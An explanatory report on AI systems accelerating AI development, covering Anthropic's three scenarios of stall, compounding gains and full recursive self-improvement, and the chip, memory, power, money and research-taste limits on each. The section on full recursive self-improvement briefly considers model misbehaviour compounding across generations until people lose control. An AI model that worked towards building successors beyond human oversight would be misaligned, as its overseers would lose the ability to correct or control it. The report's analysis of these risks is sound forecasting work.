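# Stall, compounding gains or full recursive self-improvement: three scenarios for AI-accelerated AI development

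## The three scenarios and the ideas behind them

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the idea that AI systems could design and build better AI systems, which would then build better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched a version of it in 1965, and for decades it remained a thought experiment about machines that nobody knew how to make. It had become a practical matter by 2026, when the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, had begun using their current models to do much of the work of building the next ones.

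In *When AI builds itself*, an essay published by Anthropic on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. Favaro heads Anthropic's research institute and Clark is one of its co-founders. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its programming agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain. They also say that Claude cannot yet design its own successor. The essay sets out three ways AI development could go: a stall, compounding gains with humans in charge, and full recursive self-improvement.

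### The three futures

In the stall, AI capabilities stop improving quickly while existing systems keep spreading through the economy. Favaro and Clark picture this as an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows as it nears a limit and flattens. They suggest several possible limits. More computing power and data might be unable to produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then require a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the network design that current frontier models share. The limit could also be physical, such as the capacity of chip factories, electricity grids or the links between machines. A sudden loss of chips or power could also cause a stall. People would presumably still choose what to research, and the pace would depend on when someone found the new idea or built the power stations needed.

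Favaro and Clark expect major changes even if capabilities stay at their mid-2026 level. Their example is Project Glasswing. In its first weeks, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, so many that the bottleneck moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. They think a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. Governments would have more time to adapt than under compounding gains or full recursive self-improvement.

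Favaro and Clark include the stall "for completeness" and do not think it likely. They argue that every capability Anthropic can measure has followed the same curve, and that the curve has not bent. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. In the logistic, the textbook S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at nine-tenths of its original rate. A ceiling three or four doublings away would therefore be hard to distinguish from continued exponential growth.

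Under compounding gains, AI does most of the work of AI development and capabilities keep rising, but humans still choose the research directions and judge the results. The steps that people still perform set the pace, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit. As Claude produced more code, human review became the bottleneck, and staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Favaro and Clark think the world is probably heading into this scenario, and they expect 100 people in it to do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, in government services as well as business. The same leverage would be available to a state that wanted to watch its whole population, or to anyone running an influence operation tailored to each person.

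In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their successors without needing human researchers. The pace would depend entirely on computing power and how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently. People would mostly oversee and check an expanding "virtual lab". Favaro and Clark expect the systems' research skills to carry over to the rest of science. They are least certain about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Models good enough at research might solve it, or might be wise enough to stop. But the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might also compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. In any case, Favaro and Clark do not expect daily life to speed up as much as research, because learning the effects of taking a drug for decades would still take decades and elections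 would still follow the constitutional schedule.

They call this future plausible if the technical trends continue and AI develops the ingenuity behind transformative human ideas. The essay gives no probability, but Clark has made a much bolder forecast elsewhere. He sees a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement, according to *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist report syndicated in the Hindustan Times. If Clark is right, compounding gains would probably be a brief stage before full recursive self-improvement.

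### Anthropic's stake in the answer

Anthropic sells the technology whose progress it is forecasting. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing the week before the essay appeared, and had recently reached a valuation of $965 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Critics immediately linked the essay to the company's commercial interests, and mostly targeted its proposal that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" ahead of the listing, in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. David Sacks, who advised Donald Trump on AI, had earlier accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hold back its rivals. The company rejects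 the charge.

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call to slow down was genuine. He also said that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful but does not amount to "a great leap".

The sums have grown since. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and six co-founders, including Clark, own shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and that the company has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. A stall, the scenario Favaro and Clark set aside, would probably hurt the owners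 of such a company more than continued progress would.

That is a good reason to scrutinize their ranking, but a motive doesn't prove a forecast wrong. Anthropic's leaders have worried about runaway AI for years, and the Hindustan Times report judged them apparently sincere. After the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

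Outside checking would help more than pledges. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. So the public can read METR's conclusions but can't follow much of the reasoning behind them.

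### How companies build a frontier model

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training feeds the network a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until it predicts the text well. Further training then rewards useful behaviour. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits one such method with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. In this method, the model writes out an attempt at a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. Training compute is the computation used in both stages of training.

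Researchers test new ideas on small models first, because trying every one on a full-sized model would cost far too much. The changes that work become candidates for the full-sized training run. The computation used in these tests is called experimental compute. Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model, whether it is answering a customer or working as a research agent inside the company that made it.

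Favaro and Clark sort the human work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training run. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. In engineering, Claude can work out how to solve a loosely described problem, while a human supplies the goal. In research, it can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it still falls well short at choosing goals. Choosing goals is a large part of what researchers call taste, which means knowing which problems and experiments deserve the effort, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

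Some of the work fits neither category neatly. For instance, people have to find new sources of training data. According to the Hindustan Times report, an AI system may write all of a company's code some time before it can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

Research contributes better methods to the next model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, track these through algorithmic efficiency, which they define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency doubles. One simple measure is the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. This measure is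 partial, since a method that helps a model as small as GPT-2 may help a large one by a different amount.

In an experiment in early 2026, an AI system worked on almost exactly this quantity. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team who now works for Anthropic, had built a chatbot about as capable as GPT-2 and spent months cutting its training time to just over two hours on a single computer with eight chips. In March he handed the job to an AI agent, Autoresearch. A week later, training took one hour and 39 minutes, an 18 per cent improvement on his own work. He said in the Hindustan Times report that he had not touched anything. The agent made mundane changes that Karpathy had missed, such as better starting values and a wider window of text for the model to attend to.

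The same report includes an example of a much smaller gain in training a full-scale model. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found better ways to multiply matrices, which sped up the training of Google's flagship Gemini model by 1 per cent.

Better methods and more training compute produce a more capable model, which then helps to find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. The dispute over the three scenarios is largely about how strong this loop is and what might interrupt it.

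### Measuring capability

One of two measures that come up constantly in that dispute is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish such a task much sooner. Favaro and Clark cite horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. They put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven, so horizons that used to grow about 3.3-fold a year now grow about eightfold.

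*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update of the series, forecasts that the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. The measure also has an upper limit because METR's tasks do not get much longer than 16 hours, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least that long.

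The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything on it right, and combining many eases that problem. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calculations but warn that both it and the time horizon have flaws. Salvaggio argues more broadly that benchmarks capture only the kinds of problem that fit on a test, typically ones with answers a program can check. Choosing a good research direction is hard to test that way, so a model could improve steadily on both measures without anyone learning much about its research taste.

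### What "recursive self-improvement" means

People who argue about recursive self-improvement often mean different things by it. In the loosest sense, a technology improves itself whenever it helps make more or better versions of itself. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls this weak recursion in his newsletter essay *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. AI has been improving itself in this sense for years.

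Favaro and Clark mean something much stricter, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Ball calls this strong recursion, and as far as he knows, no technology has ever achieved it.

Cunningham and colleagues find "recursive self-improvement" used so inconsistently that they mostly avoid the term and ask about speed instead. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress in AI capabilities that keeps getting faster even if outside inputs such as human labour and training compute stop growing. In their basic model, this happens only if a 1 per cent improvement in the stock of methods raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

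Automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI systems and still see progress slow each year because the easy discoveries were gone or chips were scarce. Good held that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, for these reasons. Progress could also keep accelerating while a few humans still made some of the decisions.

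The reaction to METR's assessment shows how much the definition of recursion affects the conclusions people draw. METR found that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Ball reports that some prominent people in AI safety said the finding made them feel physically ill. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion in it but almost none of strong recursion, because he suspects that humans very often specified the tasks.

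Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature, sets another test, which is that gains must strengthen the capacity to produce further gains. Repeated optimisation alone is not enough. Karpathy's Autoresearch experiment seems to fall short of that, since it improved a small chatbot and nothing in the account suggests that the agent itself became a better researcher. Wen does find systems that, in limited settings, got better at producing their own later updates, but the studies do not yet establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

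From here on, this report uses "full recursive self-improvement" as Favaro and Clark do, to mean AI systems that design and build their successors without needing human researchers. The term implies nothing about speed, for which this report uses "self-sustaining acceleration".

### Where the scenarios part

Whether AI acquires research taste determines which scenario follows, compounding gains or full recursive self-improvement. If it never does, people will keep setting the direction of research, however much of the other work they delegate. Favaro and Clark have early data, which they admit is narrow, suggesting that models are getting better at choosing the next step in a research session.

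Taste alone would not guarantee fast progress, because testing ideas still requires chips. Suppose a laboratory had a million new AI researchers but no more experimental compute than before. It would speed up if careful thought could replace some of the experiments, but if each idea needed its own run, most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI capabilities and experimental compute are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other.

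Discoveries may also get harder as the easy ones run out. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI's contribution to AI research would have to grow faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries. Otherwise, full recursive self-improvement could begin and then peter out.

All of this assumes a continuing supply of chips, electricity and money. Despite gains in efficiency, newer models take more computing power to train than their predecessors did, which ties progress to the pace of data-centre construction, according to the Hindustan Times report. Helen Toner, who leads a think-tank at Georgetown University, points out in the report that laboratories must divide their computing capacity between paying customers, training future models and open-ended research. A popular product therefore takes chips, at least temporarily,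 from the research that would improve it. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, progress could stall even at a laboratory whose AI systems had excellent taste.

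## Why shortages of chips, electricity or money could cause a stall

A shortage of chips, electricity or money would cause a stall only if supply stopped growing fast, progress depended on that growth, and better algorithms couldn't make up the difference. All of this could happen even if the AI were good at research, so evidence that models are getting better at research, which makes up most of Favaro and Clark's essay, does little to rule out such a stall.

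### Training has grown faster than the supply of chips

Sales of AI computing power are still growing quickly, but more slowly than at the start of the boom. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

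Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth came from longer training runs, whose length has risen about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, give or take two years. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives almost the same figure, 3.55-fold a year, for growth in the raw computing power of successive frontier training systems, based on the number of chips in each.

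Even 3.6-fold is well above 2.5-fold. The leading laboratories have made up the difference by taking a growing share of the world's chips, which they cannot do forever. So training compute will probably grow more slowly even if chip factories keep expanding at their present rate. Whether its growth nearly stops depends on the factories, the power supply and the money.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. In 2026 chips replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new computing capacity, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank. TSMC has run the production lines for today's best AI chips at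 or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly by putting off maintenance. Customers have booked its newest lines through 2028.

TSMC could have built more factories sooner, but the industry had recent reasons to be cautious. During the pandemic, customers who feared a shortage ordered the same chips twice, and manufacturers expanded to meet orders that then disappeared. TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so those decisions still limit how many chips anyone can buy.

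TSMC now plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The company expects output from its newest process to more than double in 2027. According to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026), it also plans to open two more factories in Tainan, one in early 2027 and one in early 2028, and a second factory in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule.

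Advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into one unit, was the main bottleneck in 2023. The shortage has eased since, but analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of limited packaging capacity. In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company still could not fully meet demand.

Memory looks like a tighter constraint. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. They could still outbid phone makers for logic, but were already bidding mostly against each other for HBM. The three big suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, can convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, but a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many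 wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the memory industry's worst shortage ever in 2027 and expects demand to exceed supply beyond 2030 (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*). The chairman of its parent group said that producing more wafers would take at least four to five years (Digital Watch, *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*, 2026). CNews reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, that it will make in 2027, and expects shortages to continue in 2028 (*Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*, 2026).

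These forecasts come from people who sell memory and who gain if worried customers sign long contracts. Samsung's long-term contracts already cover 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity. Herbst (2026), *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports a shorter estimate from the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, who expects the worst to be over by mid-2027 but thinks supply and demand are unlikely to balance before late 2028. Memory makers have a long history of building too much in good years, which helped to cut the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

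Investors seem to remember this. By September 2026, shares in Samsung and SK Hynix had fallen 38 per cent from their peaks in three months, to about three times the next year's expected earnings (Kim, 2026, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*). Shares rarely get that cheap unless buyers expect profits to collapse. Kwak himself conceded in August that nobody knows exactly how long the shortage will last (Borecraft, 2026, *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end*). A forecast of shortage through 2027 looks well supported, but extending it through 2030 is closer to a guess.

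Output can also grow quickly during a shortage. Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* that analysts expect HBM production to meet only about 60 per cent of demand at the end of 2027, but production could still reach a record that year. A stall requires output to grow slowly, which the shortage figures don't show because they measure only how far supply falls short of demand.

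### Electricity

A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Leading chips do about 40 per cent more computation per watt each year, so if total computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the power it needed would grow about 1.8-fold. At that rate, AI data centres would need nearly six times as much power after three years.

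Computing capacity at the largest single site has grown faster still, doubling every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost around $35 billion. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier, and has forecast a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027.

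A site of that size needs power stations and a grid connection that can carry the load. Without both, the chips would sit in warehouses. Power was the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and it could become so again once more chips arrive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the bottleneck "goes back and forth". Wei said of 2026, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption."

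Power and chip shortages can also make each other worse. CNAS points out that a company expecting to run short of power will order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. There may then be too few chips when more power becomes available.

### Money

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it for AI. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This was nearly 1 per cent of world output and was already taking most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies leading the construction. These companies can't keep increasing their spending as fast as they have in recent years for long without borrowing heavily or earning much more.

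The Korean brokerage KB Securities estimates that cloud companies plan to spend $1.3 trillion on AI in 2027, up 60 per cent from 2026. It also expects memory's share of AI infrastructure spending to rise from 40 per cent to 57 per cent over the same period. Together, these figures imply that spending on everything except memory would rise by only about 15 per cent. KB was arguing that memory shares were cheap, so its estimates deserve some caution. But if they are roughly right, much of the extra money will go towards higher memory prices, and computing power will grow more slowly than budgets.

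The laboratories' own revenue has risen very quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's spending on the same things is growing threefold a year, and its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These sums are still small beside $1 trillion, though the comparison is a little unfair because many of the chips serve advertising, video and other business that isn't included in the laboratories' revenue.

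Some investors doubt that AI revenue will grow fast enough to pay for new data centres, and rising interest rates are making them more expensive, according to onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026). In the same article, the consultancy Gartner warns of possible write-downs on projects worth $3.5 trillion and expects 80 per cent of specialist AI data centre operators to face closure or takeover in the coming years.

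### How long a shortage would last

Lead times determine how quickly money can end a shortage. These are the estimates in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*:

| What a company needs | Typical lead time |
| --- | --- |
| Tens of thousands of chips, bought from existing production | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
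| A very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

As AI companies grow, they run out of quick ways to add compute and have to rely on slower ones. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time. Longer lead times also make investors wait longer to see how one round paid off, and they are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to the next before they know. A simple extrapolation would give OpenAI a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch's estimate, which accounts for the longer lead times, is around 2035.

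That forecast already looks somewhat pessimistic. It assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and spending has since grown faster. Data centres can also be built much faster than usual. Elon Musk's company xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of its size would typically have taken one to two years. But nobody has built a leading-edge chip factory nearly that fast. If AI companies use up the existing factories' capacity, they could easily have to wait until the end of the decade for new ones.

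### How much would progress slow?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026) that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His argument starts from the small gains that each extra unit of compute brings. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that halving the remaining error in a model's predictions takes about a million times as much compute. Progress has looked steady because companies kept multiplying the compute they used.

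In recent years much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning, and Ord thinks the period when it could be scaled up with relatively little extra compute is ending. Suppose a company uses a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the initial training on text. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by ten raises the total from 1.1 times the pre-training compute to 2 times, and multiplying it by ten again raises the total to 11 times. Ord expects companies to manage both steps, since OpenAI had already used about ten times the usual pre-training compute for its model GPT-4.5. After that, further increases would require as much extra compute as any other kind of scaling. *METR Time Horizons* bases its forecast of a slowdown on much the same limit.

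Companies can also let a finished model work for longer on each question, but the cost rises steeply. Scores on a benchmark that ignores cost could therefore keep rising after the practical gains had shrunk. Like Salvaggio, Ord doubts that benchmarks reflect progress on problems whose answers a program can't check.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord suggests that scaling might become perhaps half as important as before, but he does not predict a stop, and he allows that a new idea could revive scaling. He expected only a little slowing in 2026, so rapid progress that year is weak evidence against his view. His millionfold figure needs care because it measures errors in predicting text, and a small fall in those errors can come with a large rise in what a model can do.

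Better algorithms can offset some of the slowdown. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If a shortage cuts the growth of training compute to 1.5-fold, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold.

Capabilities tend to rise with each multiplication of effective compute, so it makes sense to compare the two in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fifteenfold growth is 1.18 orders of magnitude a year and 4.5-fold growth is 0.65, a fall of about 44 per cent. At the faster rate, Ord's millionfold increase would take about five years. At the slower rate it would take a little over nine. The outcome depends heavily on what happens to algorithms:

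| Training compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Change in pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 1.18 | – |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 0.65 | −44% |
| None | 3× | 3× | 0.48 | −59% |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.25× | 0.35 | −70% |
| 1.5× | None | 1.5× | 0.18 | −85% |

Even if training compute stopped growing, threefold algorithmic gains would preserve about two-fifths of the original pace. That would be a big change for the companies involved, but hardly a stall. A chip shortage would cause a stall only if it also slowed the discovery of better algorithms, or if those discoveries stopped for some other reason. It might slow that discovery, since Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

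*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, makes a similar calculation. Even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, effective compute would still rise tenfold every 1.6 years, given yearly gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from better hardware. The reply concludes that capabilities would keep growing immensely. This conclusion follows only if algorithms keep improving as fast as they did when compute was plentiful.

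### Ways around a shortage

Better models can help pay for more chips. OpenAI says, "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute." Anthropic fit this pattern in 2026, when its revenue and its spending on compute both soared. The loop works more slowly for the whole industry, because when every laboratory has more money and the chip factories are full, much of the money goes into higher prices. The cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, which design AI chips.

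High prices do eventually lead companies to build factories, as with TSMC's expansion. The loop could still fail if training costs rose faster than the value of the resulting models. That value may grow faster than the length of the tasks a model can do, because a system that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than two systems that can each finish half. One participant in the discussion with Ord thinks, probably rightly, that valuing the work at a fixed hourly wage is too simple. On that assumption, a model that can do tasks twice as long would be worth only twice as much and couldn't justify more than twice the cost.

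Chips are also improving, with computation per dollar roughly doubling every two and a half years, so a company with a fixed budget can keep adding computing power. One source of gains is nearly exhausted, because designers have already cut the precision of the numbers that chips work with from 32 bits to 8 or 4. But measures of raw computation may understate the progress that matters for AI research. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by Epoch AI's index, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The supply of AI agents to do research could therefore grow faster than the chip figures suggest, even if the compute for their experiments did not.

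Finally, laboratories can take chips from other users. At the end of 2025 the five best-supplied AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A laboratory can also move chips from serving customers to training and research, but this reduces its revenue.

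Leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's total only until they hold most of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world's total triples. They double their share in two and a half years and hold around 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. It also sees no reason to expect a "wall" when the reallocation ends, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if investment stayed flat.

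### A sudden loss of supply

All of this assumes that supply grows more slowly but never fails, while Anthropic's essay also allows for a shock. The most obvious danger is in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. If a war, a blockade or an earthquake shut its factories there, laboratories would keep the chips they already had but get very few new ones. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and its growth would fall to almost nothing within months of a shutdown. TSMC's factories abroad could replace only part of the output, and new ones would take years to build. The industry is similarly dependent on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest features on advanced chips.

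A much milder shock, the chip shortage during the pandemic, cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic and then found that other customers had taken their place. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each.

If TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped, training compute would at best stay flat, as in the zero-growth calculation. Laboratories would also have to choose between using their chips to serve customers and using them to run experiments, which would probably slow algorithmic progress too. A prolonged power failure could be worse while it lasted, because it would shut down the chips laboratories already had.

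A financial crash would probably do more harm to the next round of data-centre construction than to research in the year it happened. Investors could lose hundreds of billions of dollars and refuse to pay for new data centres, but the existing chips would still work. Bankrupt owners would sell or rent them cheaply, perhaps to laboratories that had been short of them.

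## Why a lack of research taste could cause a stall

Progress could also stall even with plenty of chips and power, if more data and compute do not give AI systems research taste. They would then run experiments ever faster without getting better at choosing them.

If models lacked research taste, people could still choose the directions, as they do under compounding gains. This lack would cause a stall only if further tuning and scaling of today's methods also achieved little, so that the next big advance had to wait for a new idea, such as a successor to the Transformer. Anthropic's essay describes ideas on that scale as arriving years apart. If models couldn't find the next one, capabilities might barely improve until people did, however well the models wrote code.

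### The case that progress needs a new idea

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen of them distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

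A PhD student gave the fullest version of the sceptical case. The student thought language models could brainstorm easy ideas but not groundbreaking ones, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data, so they miss the exceptions, which even experts with decades of experience struggle to identify.

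Two interviewees said the difficulty lies in validation, because AI systems can produce any number of ideas but someone still has to separate the good from the bad. Other sceptics expected self-improving systems to get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. They argued that escaping it would take a fundamental breakthrough. A professor in the same study disagreed, describing AI research as a huge search through design choices that enough compute could automate.

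The student's argument is stronger against training by imitation than against the Transformer. A model that only imitates text will drift towards the typical, but reinforcement learning can make rare successes more common if there is a way to recognise them. So the missing piece might be a reliable way to judge research ideas, and nothing in the argument suggests that a different network design would provide one.

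### Is taste just intelligence?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) defines research taste as an intuitive sense of which ideas might work. Other researchers include choosing what to read, designing experiments or interpreting the results. If taste were just intelligence applied to research, models that are better at everything else should also have better taste. Two benchmarks from late 2026 give conflicting results on whether they do.

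*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste separately from coding skill. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 always did the programming. The eight problems included choosing training data and defending a model against adversarial prompts, and each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt at each problem set the standard.

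Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, reached scores comparable to the experts' with less than half the computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that it was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have improved mostly by reaching a good result sooner.

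Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested an earlier stage of research. They gave six language models the literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with the papers people published in the following eight months. Human papers also differ from one another, so the researchers used the overlap among human papers as the standard. The proposals' overlap with the human papers was 26 per cent of that standard for the literature cited and 18 per cent for the ideas.

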